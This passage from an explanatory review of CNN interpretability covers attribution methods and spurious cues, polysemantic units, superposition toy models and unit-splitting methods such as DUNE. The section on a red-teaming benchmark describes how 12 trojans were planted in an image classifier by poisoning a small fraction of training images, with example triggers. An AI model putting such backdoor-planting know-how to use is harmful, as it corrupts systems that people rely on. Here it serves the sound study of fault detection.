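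The third row simulates someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this person no warning. This is clearly right for guided backpropagation, whose maps look much the same for both networks. The other methods' maps did differ between the networks, but someone with only one network couldn't compare them, and a difference in the maps of untagged images might not suggest a tag anyway.

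TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false alarms. It didn't reliably detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the scores for the faulty and normal networks weren't significantly different. Influence functions had a similar limitation. The cue was more common in the most influential training images for faulty networks, but only when the test image also contained it.

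Someone who already suspects a tag has little need for these methods, because they can paste the tag onto other images and count how many change class. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish that their networks were faulty. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to paste into an image, such as a person's gender.

### Would people recommend the faulty network?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible spurious cues and didn't warn the other. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

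| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty network only if they had received a warning and saw TCAV scores. Those who received a warning but no explanation did not reject it, and their median response was 4.

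The results without a warning are a little more encouraging than the paper's conclusion suggests. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. But 3 is only the midpoint of the scale, and people who doubt a network may still not know what is wrong with it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) keeps the general approach of comparing explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, but proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation. Its subtitle makes the opposite claim, that some of these methods may be effective for unknown cues. Two sets of explanations could well differ measurably without the difference being obvious to a person who sees only one of them.

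### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could find a fault from synthesised pictures. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a fault that makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. To plant them, they altered or relabelled about 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 1,500 images per trojan and trained the network for two more passes through the data. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

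| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally present | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any image, and the others worked on only one class. For example, a strawberry patch made the network classify red wolves as geese. The natural objects are probably the most realistic triggers, since networks trained on ImageNet also learn to associate forks with food.

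Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patches. This test favours the methods, because anyone with such images already has an example of the fault. They measured the correlation between each map and the patch's location for 100 images, on both the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same trojans. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though a few others, including the plain gradient, were modestly better than it on average. The measure is somewhat strict, since a network might recognise the emoji by its smile alone, and a correct map would then miss most of the patch.

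They then tested nine methods that synthesise pictures without needing an image that contains the trigger. A separate group of 100 people evaluated each method. For each trojan, they saw ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods, bringing the total to 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method brought people's average accuracy above 50%. If people either recognise the trigger or guess at random, with a 12.5% chance of being right, an accuracy of 50% means they recognised it in 43% of cases, because (0.5 − 0.125)/0.875 = 0.43. None of the methods reliably helped with the style triggers. Showing the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

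The Fourier method of feature visualisation was among the worst. A version that uses a small network to draw the picture did much better when it targeted the output for the wrong class. Picturing individual units in the second-to-last layer helped less than picturing the output, even though Casper and colleagues chose the ten units that contributed most to that output. They suggest that a trigger activates a combination of units, and that pictures of single units show many things unrelated to the trigger.

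The other good methods came from research on adversarial attacks. Two of them use an image generator to design a patch that can be pasted into many different photographs to make the network give the wrong answer. This objective is closer to the fault than maximising a unit's activation in an otherwise empty picture.

People in this experiment had a much easier task than discovering an unsuspected fault, because they chose from a list that included the right answer and saw pictures targeting the class that Casper and colleagues knew to be affected. Someone auditing an ordinary ImageNet network might have to inspect pictures for all 1,000 classes without knowing whether there is a fault to find. Trojans also tend to leave unusually strong associations in a network, so real faults may be harder to spot. However, the experiment covered only 12 trojans and one multiple-choice format, which is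 limited evidence for dismissing a method.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmark became a public competition. Entrants proposed new methods to help crowd workers identify trojans in a network of this size. One of the four featured entries set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers conclude that it is still hard to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

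### Faults that nobody planted

SNAFUE, one of the methods in the 2023 benchmark, can also search for natural faults. It looks for real photographs that mislead a network when pasted into other photographs. It first synthesises ten adversarial patches for a chosen pair of classes, then searches 265,457 photographic patches for those with the most similar activations in the second-to-last layer. It discards any patch for which the target class is already among the network's ten best guesses, tests the 300 closest matches, and keeps the ten that work best.

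Casper and colleagues ran this on a ResNet-18, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the network most often confused it with. Some results pointed to biases in the training photographs. For example, pictures of young children made the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Other results were stranger, such as the network's association of black-and-white birds with killer whales.

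Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the target class in at least half of the photographs tested. Pieces of the target class itself, pasted in as a control, worked 10.4% of the time. So patches chosen to exclude the target class were about two thirds as effective, though each covered about 15% of the photograph.

The search was much less successful with classes that don't resemble each other. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs and traffic lights, to simulate a self-driving car failing to detect a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 photographic patches worked on at least half of the images.

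SNAFUE doesn't require anyone to describe the fault in advance, and the fault needn't appear in any single photograph, because the search creates new combinations. But it produces a set of ten patches for each pair of classes, and a person still has to work out what the patches in each set have in common. For this network alone, that would mean interpreting 5,000 sets.

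## Why does one unit respond to unrelated things?

Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e is the best-known example of a polysemantic unit. Its diverse pictures in *Feature Visualization* showed cats, foxes and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Because its pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, they reject the idea that it detects something subtle that cats and cars share.

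Units that respond to unrelated things make it much harder to trace a computation through the network. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between those meanings. The same weights are used for all of them, so we can't examine each connection separately.

### Several meanings, or one that nobody has noticed?

A unit can respond to things that look very different and still have a single meaning. The pictures for unit 9 in mixed5a, for example, all show balls, though of several kinds. GoogLeNet also detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads in separate groups of units over three layers, then combines them in units that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", and call it "polysemantic" if the cases are unrelated.

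Whether the things a unit responds to are related is partly a matter of judgement. One of Mu and Andreas's units looked like an arbitrary mixture of cradles, buses and fire escapes until they noticed that all three have vertical rails. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that seemingly polysemantic units often detect one coherent pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept in its own right, so in their view a unit is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary.

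By that definition, "cat or car" is also a concept, so we can't use the definition to decide whether unit 55 detects one pattern or several. We could instead test a prediction. A common factor for unit 55 would have to cover furry legs as well as car fronts. Anyone who proposes one should be able to draw new images that contain only that factor and show that they activate the unit.

Estimates of how common polysemantic units are, such as Mu and Andreas's 31%, depend on similar judgements. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) automates the judgement for a ResNet-50. Its index is high if the images that activate a unit most fall into separate groups that match labelled categories and differ in meaning as measured by CLIP. The index was much higher in later layers. But later layers respond more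 to objects, which labels describe well, so the index may miss early units that mix textures or edges.

### Five features in two units

The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

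Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether this can happen in very small networks. The input is a list x of made-up feature values. A layer with fewer units than features compresses the list, and the network then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, h contains the units' activations, and b is a constant for each feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on important features more heavily.

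Suppose there are five features and two units, and the directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature with a value of 1 then produces these activations:

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of its direction | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| First unit | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

If features 1, 2 and 5 are cat faces, car fronts and foxes, the first unit responds strongly to cat faces and weakly to the other two, even if cats and cars have nothing in common. With a rectifier, as in GoogLeNet, it wouldn't respond to features 3 and 4 at all.

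To read a feature back, the network measures the activation along that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The rectifier removes the negative readings, and setting b to −0.31 removes the two false readings of 0.31. This also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, but slightly larger weights, with b adjusted to match, can bring it back to 1. A feature with a value of 0.5 would then give a reading of only 0.28, so the recovery isn't perfect.

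The error can be worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the units' activations are 0.19 and 0.59, and the readings for features 1 to 5, before adding b, are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The highest reading is for feature 2, which is absent.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of five features is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, 81% of inputs contain at least two. If each is present in 5% of inputs, 2.3% contain at least two, and if each is present in 1%, 0.1% do.

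In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error when two features share one unit. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), with probability p of being present. The first feature raises the unit's activation by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. If both are present, they cancel out and the network recovers neither, so the expected error is 2p². If the unit represents only the first feature, the network cannot recover the second, and the expected error is p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

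Features can share a unit this way because of the rectifier. Without it, even the best weighting of the shared unit's output accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. When Elhage and colleagues trained a version of their network without a rectifier, superposition never appeared.

Overlaps can be much smaller in a wide layer. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the largest overlap among d directions in a layer of m units,

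√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))),

where the overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For 1,000 features in 512 units, the limit is only 0.03, compared with 0.61 for five features in two units.

### What happened as features became rarer

Elhage and colleagues varied how often each feature was present (nonzero). When all the features were usually present, a network with five features and two units represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, first in pairs with opposite directions. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. When one of these features became rare enough, the network no longer represented it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

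In networks with 20 features and five units, the less important features began to share units first. In experiments with two features and one unit, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly change the best arrangement. The feature could go from being ignored to sharing the unit, or from sharing the unit to having it to itself.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. When all the feature directions have length 1, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between the feature's direction and every direction, including itself. In the pentagon, it is 1/(1 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10) = 2/5. In a network with 400 features and 30 units, the fractions clustered around a few values, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. They suspect that some of this geometry is specific to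 their toy model, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Importance, chance and rotation

Scherlis and colleagues (2022) extended the superposition account by asking which features share dimensions. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it gets, and the capacities in a layer of m units add up to at most m. In their toy model, training gives capacity to the features for which it reduces the loss most. With two units, for example, the most important feature might get a capacity of 1, the next two 1/2 each, and the rest none. Polysemantic units should then mostly carry features of middling importance.

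Lecomte and colleagues (2023) proposed a different cause. Random starting weights can favour the same unit for two features by chance, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. Suppose each of 100 features settles in whichever of 1,000 units its starting weights favoured. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so we expect about five shared pairs even though at least 900 units are unused. Polysemantic units can therefore form even if the network has enough units for every feature, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

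It is hard to tell these two causes apart by widening a layer, because polysemantic units should become rarer either way. If a shortage of units causes them, they should disappear once there are enough units. Chance overlaps should also become less common, since using 10,000 units in the example would reduce the expected number of shared pairs from five to one half. The 2023 comparison of nine networks found that larger networks were no easier to interpret, but the larger networks may also have learned more features.

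Comparing networks trained from different random starts might be more informative, because if features share a unit by chance, the combinations should differ between networks. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found patterns of interference that two small language models shared and that also transferred to larger ones. They take this as evidence that polysemanticity is not purely random, but convolutional networks may differ from language models.

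A unit can also be polysemantic because the features' directions don't line up with the units. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that start with one unit each and then have their directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and the network can recover both exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions, not by what single units respond to.

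### How much of this is known about real CNNs?

Units like mixed4e 55 are well documented in trained CNNs, but there is much less evidence about why they exist. The most direct evidence comes from *Zoom In*, which traces how GoogLeNet detects cars. In layer mixed4c, one unit responds only to cars, using detectors for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors.

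Olah and colleagues argue that this mixing is "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then combined them again. They think it saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Superposition explains this better than an inability to separate cars from dogs does. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show that the layer has more features than units. A rotation like the one described by Shi and colleagues could also spread a feature over several units.

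To confirm superposition in a CNN layer, researchers would need to identify the layer's features, find their directions, and show that the directions overlap and the features can still be recovered. This is easy in a toy model, where the researchers chose the features and can read the directions from the weights, but in a trained CNN they must estimate both. The pentagons, the abrupt changes, the division of capacity by importance and the chance collisions are all results from toy models. Superposition is still the usual explanation in overviews such as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*.

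### Are the axes better than random directions?

If features needn't line up with units, why do researchers study single units at all? Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units seemed just as meaningful as single units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among the observations that led to the modern discussion of polysemantic units. In 2017, Network Dissection found the opposite. The 80% drop in concepts mentioned earlier came from rotating a layer's axes at random, which turns each axis into a random combination of units.

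*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do, and describes this as broadly consistent with both results. The studies behind those results also used different standards. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest activations, whereas Network Dissection measures how well the active pixels match a labelled concept over a whole dataset.

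A random direction can look like a detector for one concept if we check only its strongest images, yet match that concept poorly if we check everything that activates it. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 for snow, another has an activation of 4 for wheels, and a direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A snowy photograph then scores 6 and a photograph of a wheel scores 3.2. The nine strongest images would all show snow, so the direction would look like a snow detector. But if the activation threshold is 3, the wheels count too, which lowers the match with "snow".

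The rectifier is another reason to expect the axes to be special. If two units receive 3 and −1, the rectifier outputs 3 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates 2.83 and 1.41. The rectifier leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 again. The result therefore depends on which axes the rectifier uses. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and suggest that they may make features more likely to line up with units, though they don't guarantee it. The earlier ablations of random directions also suggest that the axes are special.

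Single units are therefore a better starting point than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. In the pentagon, feature 1 lies exactly along the first unit, and no feature lies along the second. A search limited to the two units would find one feature clearly and miss the other four, and random directions would rarely do better. *Feature Visualization* said in 2017 that there was "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether any were particularly meaningful.

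## How can the patterns mixed in one unit be separated?

A horse's head and neck may activate the same unit, but they appear at different positions in the image and may activate it through different units in the layer below. Researchers have used both differences to separate a unit's patterns. A 2018 method uses position, searching each feature map for responses that keep a consistent position relative to other parts of the object. Several newer methods sort a unit's responses by the lower-layer units that caused them. One of these can replace the unit with several clearer ones without changing the network's output.

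### Sorting responses by position

In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) started from the peaks in a unit's feature map. Some peaks mark parts of an object, and others mark textures or background. They reasoned that if a peak marks a horse's ear, other units should respond to neighbouring parts, such as the face, at roughly the same distance and in the same direction from the ear in every photograph of a horse. A peak caused by background clutter has no regular neighbours.

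An explanatory graph records these regularities. It has one layer for each convolutional layer it covers. Each node stands for one part pattern of one unit, so a unit that responds to both the head and the neck has a separate node for each. An edge links a node to one in the layer above if the two patterns tend to occur together at a stable relative position.

Suppose an ear node has edges to a face node and a neck node, and that the ear is typically 20 pixels above the face and 60 pixels above the neck. In a new photograph, the face is at a height of 100 pixels and the neck at 64. The two edges put the ear at 120 and 124, so the expected height is 122 if both are equally reliable. The method then gives every position in the unit's feature map the score

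activation × closeness to the expected position,

where closeness follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and leaving out a constant factor, an activation of 6 at a height of 120 scores 6 × 0.98 = 5.9. An activation of 9 at a height of 62 scores almost nothing. The method therefore assigns the weaker peak to the ear node, and the stronger peak may go to another of the unit's nodes. This is an advantage over Network Dissection, which looks only at the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

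Nobody has to label ears or faces to fit the graph. Zhang and colleagues treat each feature map as a collection of points, with more points where the activation is higher, and explain the points as a mixture of overlapping clusters, one for each node:

1. Start with the highest convolutional layer and give each node a random expected position in the image.
2. For every activation, calculate how likely each of the unit's nodes is to account for it. An extra component absorbs activations that fit none of them.
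3. Move each node's expected position towards the activations it accounts for.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 20 rounds, then do the same for the next layer down. In the lower layers, each round also chooses the 15 nodes in the layer above that best predict a node's position.

The method needs object labels. Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs to boxes around animals of one category. For VGG-16 and two ResNets, they fine-tuned the network to tell that category from background before building the graph. The graph therefore describes a specialised version of the network and can separate only patterns that occur in that category. In a graph for cats, the cat faces and cat legs that activate unit 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e might get separate nodes, but the car fronts wouldn't appear.

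The number of nodes is also fixed in advance. For VGG-16, the graph covers four convolutional layers of 512 units each, with 20 nodes per unit in the upper two layers and 40 in the lower two, 61,440 in total. The paper's first question is how many patterns can activate a unit, but the graph doesn't directly measure this, because the researchers chose the number of nodes per unit.

### Do the nodes follow single parts?

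Zhang and colleagues tested whether a node stays on one part, using photographs of birds in which the head, back and tail were marked. They measured the distance from the node's inferred position to each landmark and calculated how much it varied between photographs. The standard deviation averaged 0.064 of the image diagonal for nodes in VGG-16, compared with 0.140 for the highest peaks of whole units. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.085 and 0.133.

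Some of this improvement may come from the position model alone. The method looks for a node's peak near an expected position, while a unit's highest peak can be anywhere in the image. A node's position would therefore vary less even if its responses were still mixed.

A more practical test was to find an animal's head in new photographs, given only three annotated heads per category. For each annotated head, the researchers selected the nodes that scored highly near it and recorded how far they were from its centre. In a new photograph, the positions of these nodes indicate where the head should be. The table shows the average error, as a normalised distance from the true position:

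| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Best other method | Reduction | Own method with part labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-Part (30 categories) | 0.125 | 0.184 | 32% | 0.134 |
| VOC Part (6 categories) | 0.177 | 0.244 | 27% | 0.177 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.086 | 0.233 | 63% | 0.092 |

The last column shows an earlier method by the same group, which uses part labels to select the patterns but locates the head with the same kind of model. Fitting the patterns without part labels evidently did not hurt performance. But because the two methods did almost equally well, much of the lead over other groups' methods may come from the shared localisation model rather than the graph.

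The task was also far from solved. On Animal-Part, the graph's predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half (an IoU of 0.5) in 39.1% of cases, compared with 31.9% for the best other method. The graph is at a disadvantage on this measure because it predicts the centre of the head but not its size.

Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of what the network has learned, and say textures are still difficult to separate. If a unit responds both to dogs' heads and to a furry texture, the graph may keep the heads and treat the fur as noise. The experiments don't measure how removing a node affects the network's answer, so they don't show whether the network uses the patterns.

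### Training clearer units first

Members of the same group also tried to summarise how a network gets from object parts to an answer. An explanation such as "the head contributed most" makes sense only if certain units represent the head and nothing else. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) therefore changed the network before explaining it, by adding a training loss that pushes each unit in the top convolutional layer to represent a single object part.

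Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe this loss in detail in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. The loss is lower when a unit's feature map has one clear peak if the part is present and none if it is absent. A map with n × n positions is compared with n² + 1 templates. Each of the first n² has its highest value at one position, and its values fall to a negative minimum further away. The last template, for images without the part, is negative everywhere. To measure how well a map fits a template, we multiply them position by position and add up the products.

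For a 3×3 map, the template for the top left corner could have the rows 1 0 −1, 0 −1 −1 and −1 −1 −1. A map with a single 6 in that corner has a fit of 6. If the map also has a 5 in the bottom right corner, the fit falls to 6 − 5 = 1. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ p(μ) p(x|μ) log(p(x|μ) / p(x)),

summed over all templates μ and feature maps x, where p(x|μ) is proportional to the exponential of the fit. Without the minus sign, this is the mutual information between the maps and the part's location, which is high if each map clearly matches one template. An extra layer also multiplies the map by the template for its highest peak and sets negative results to zero. In the example, this removes the 5.

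The loss imposes assumptions that an ordinary network needn't satisfy. It treats repeated shapes as texture, so it would penalise a wheel unit for responding to both wheels of a bicycle. It is also based on the assumption that categories don't share parts, and it pushes each unit towards one category. It therefore discourages units like the bed unit that AlexNet relied on to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels.

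For the decision trees, Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks. They left out ResNets because the filter loss isn't compatible with their shortcuts. They converted the top convolutional layer, added a new one above it, and trained the new layer and all the fully connected layers from scratch to recognise a single animal category. The trees therefore don't explain an unmodified pre-trained network.

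### A tree of reasons

The layers above the last convolutional layer consist of weighted sums and rectifiers. For a given image, each rectifier either passes its input on or outputs zero, so the class score is exactly a weighted sum of the activations below plus a constant, and the weights are the gradient of the score. Zhang and colleagues simplify this to one weight and one average activation per unit, and multiply the two to get the unit's contribution to the score.

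Every training image of the category starts as a leaf of the tree with its own list of weights. The method then repeatedly merges two nodes, choosing the pair by weighing the advantage of a shorter explanation against any loss in the ability to tell the category from other images. It stops when no merge would improve this balance.

Suppose three photographs of birds assign weights of (0.8, 0, 0.6), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) to units for the head, wings and feet. The first two photographs, perhaps of standing birds, could merge into a node with their average direction, (0.71, 0, 0.71). The third, perhaps of a bird in flight, stays separate. If a new photograph belongs to the merged node and has activations of 4, 1 and 1, the head contributes 2.8 to the score and the feet contribute 0.7. The names "head" and "feet" come from people or from marked landmarks, because the loss produces units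 without names.

The table gives the results for the modified VGG-16 on the 30 Animal-Part categories. The network itself was right 96.7% of the time. The last column compares the contributions in the tree with those from each image's own weights, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Accuracy | Match of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
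| 10th | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | one per image | 87.8% | 1.00 |

The leaves match perfectly because each one copies an image's own weights. They classify less well because the method fits them only to images of the category.

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in the nodes near the root because these give short, general explanations. These nodes predict the network's answers well, but their explanations match the actual contributions poorly. AlexNet's second-level nodes did better on this measure, but still scored only 0.37 and 0.47 on the two datasets tested.

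A separate test on birds gave a more favourable result. The researchers removed the activations belonging to one part at a time and compared the change in the score with the tree's estimate. At the second level, the average error was only 1.3% of the typical score. The paper's formula averages the errors without first making them positive, though, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. The contributions of many units can also add up to about the right total for a part even when the individual contributions are wrong.

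### Sorting responses by their causes

Position doesn't help much with a unit that responds to both cats and cars, because the two have no stable arrangement in photographs. O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) instead collected the images that activate a unit most strongly, clustered the whole layer's activations for those images, and obtained a direction for each cluster. Two photographs that activate a unit equally can end up in different clusters if they activate the other units differently.

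PURE, a method by Dreyer and colleagues (2024), measures how much each unit in the layer below contributed to each of a unit's strong responses, then clusters the responses by these contributions. If fur detectors caused some of the responses and wheel detectors caused the others, PURE can put the two kinds of response in separate groups.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, object that both methods are only "virtual" because they leave the network unchanged and don't produce new units that a researcher could visualise or switch off. The objection is fairer to PURE than to the 2023 method, because feature visualisation can optimise a direction as easily as a unit.

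Hesse and colleagues (2025) split a CNN channel into several new ones by rewriting its weights. Together, the new channels compute the same function as the original. Their method needs labels, though, and leaves a remainder with no clear meaning.

### Splitting the weights

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", combines the clustering of causes with the splitting of weights, and needs no labels. Suppose a unit takes input from three lower units, for fur, edges and wheels, with weights (2, 1, 1.5). A photograph of a dog gives the lower units activations of (3, 1, 0), and one of a car gives them (0, 1, 4). The unit's activation is 6 + 1 + 0 = 7 for the dog and 0 + 1 + 6 = 7 for the car. The totals are the same, but the lower units' contributions, (6, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 6), differ.

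Bağcı and colleagues collect many strong responses, scale each list of contributions to the same length, and cluster the lists. They then divide each weight between the clusters. If a lower unit contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster gets the whole weight. Otherwise the clusters share it equally. Here the dog cluster gets the fur weight, the car cluster gets the wheel weight, and each gets half of the edge weight:

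| | Weights | Dog | Car | Dog beside a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (fur, edge, wheel) | | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 4) |
| Original unit | (2, 1, 1.5) | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| First subunit | (2, 0.5, 0) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Second subunit | (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The subunits add up to the original unit because their weights add up to the unit's weights. The network adds the subunits together before applying any rectifier, then continues as usual. The order matters because subunits can be negative. If one subunit is 5 and the other is −3, rectifying their sum gives 2, but rectifying them separately and then adding would give 5 + 0 = 5.

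This exactness is not evidence that the split is right, because any way of dividing the weights is equally exact. For example, if we gave each subunit half of every weight, each would respond with 3.5 to dogs and 3.5 to cars.

The split also depends on the layer below keeping the patterns apart. If a single lower unit responded to both fur and wheels, the dog and the car could produce the same list of contributions. Unit 55 in mixed4e may be hard to split because the layer below it already mixes cars with dogs. The lists could still differ if cats and cars activated different combinations of those mixed units, though probably less cleanly than in the example.

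Bağcı and colleagues compare the methods as follows:

| Method | Similar result when repeated | Produces units to edit | Keeps the exact output | Works without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PURE | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Hesse and colleagues (2025) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | no | yes | no | yes |
| DUNE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

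The table compares the methods on criteria that DUNE was designed to meet, not on how well they separate patterns. The first two methods keep the exact output only because they don't alter the network. Bağcı and colleagues' experiments mainly compare DUNE with sparse autoencoders, which lose some information when they rewrite a layer. The experiments don't include PURE, O'Mahony and colleagues' method or Hesse and colleagues' method, so they don't show whether DUNE separates patterns better than the methods most similar to it.

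### Clearer on a transformer than on a CNN

Most of the evidence for DUNE comes from DINOv2, a transformer, but the appendix also reports one test on a CNN, ConvNeXt V2. Bağcı and colleagues measured the coherence of each subunit (C-Score) as the average similarity between the 100 images that activate it most, computed from the network's own activations. They also chose the single concept that best describes each subunit and measured how well it predicts the subunit's activation on new images (SIM@1). Both scores are out of 100. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder.

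| | DINOv2: coherence | Prediction | Accuracy | ConvNeXt V2: coherence | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 82.1% | 25.7 | 29.8 | 86.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 82.1% | 23.4 | 27.5 | 86.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 17.4 | 19.1 | 86.7% |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7% |
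| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.7% |

On DINOv2, DUNE had the highest score on both measures and lost no accuracy, although its lead over the archetypal SAE in prediction was small. On ConvNeXt V2, it had the highest coherence, but its prediction score was hardly better than the original units' and lower than all four autoencoders'. DUNE's main advantage, preserving accuracy, also mattered less there, because none of the autoencoders lowered the CNN's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

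The prediction score deserves more weight than the coherence score. It is a correlation over a whole set of images, and correlation was one of the five metrics that passed both tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Coherence depends only on the strongest responses, so a subunit can score well even if its weaker responses are mixed. The subunits may have had many weak, mixed responses on ConvNeXt V2. On DINOv2, DUNE had the highest prediction score of all the methods, although Bağcı and colleagues had expected weak responses to lower it.

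Three AI models, with no human judges, also compared subunits in pairs, choosing the one whose grid of nine top images was more coherent. On DINOv2, DUNE won 67% of its comparisons, the matching-pursuit SAE 57% and the original units 43%. Semi-NMF, an older method of factorising activations, won 78%, but it lowered the network's accuracy by 6 points. On ConvNeXt V2, DUNE came fourth of the six entries in the table.

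An ablation on DINOv2 shows that the improvement depends on the clustering, not just on having more units. Dividing each unit's weights into random groups gave a coherence of 35.7 and a prediction score of 13.4, close to the original units' scores.

### Repeating, editing and counting

When Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times on the same DINOv2 data, the subunits had an average similarity of 91.7% across runs, compared with 86.9% for the archetypal SAE and 13.3% for the standard sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours DUNE because the autoencoders started from different random weights each time, whereas DUNE has no random start and its runs differ only through small numerical variations in the clustering. These results don't show whether different photographs would give different subunits.

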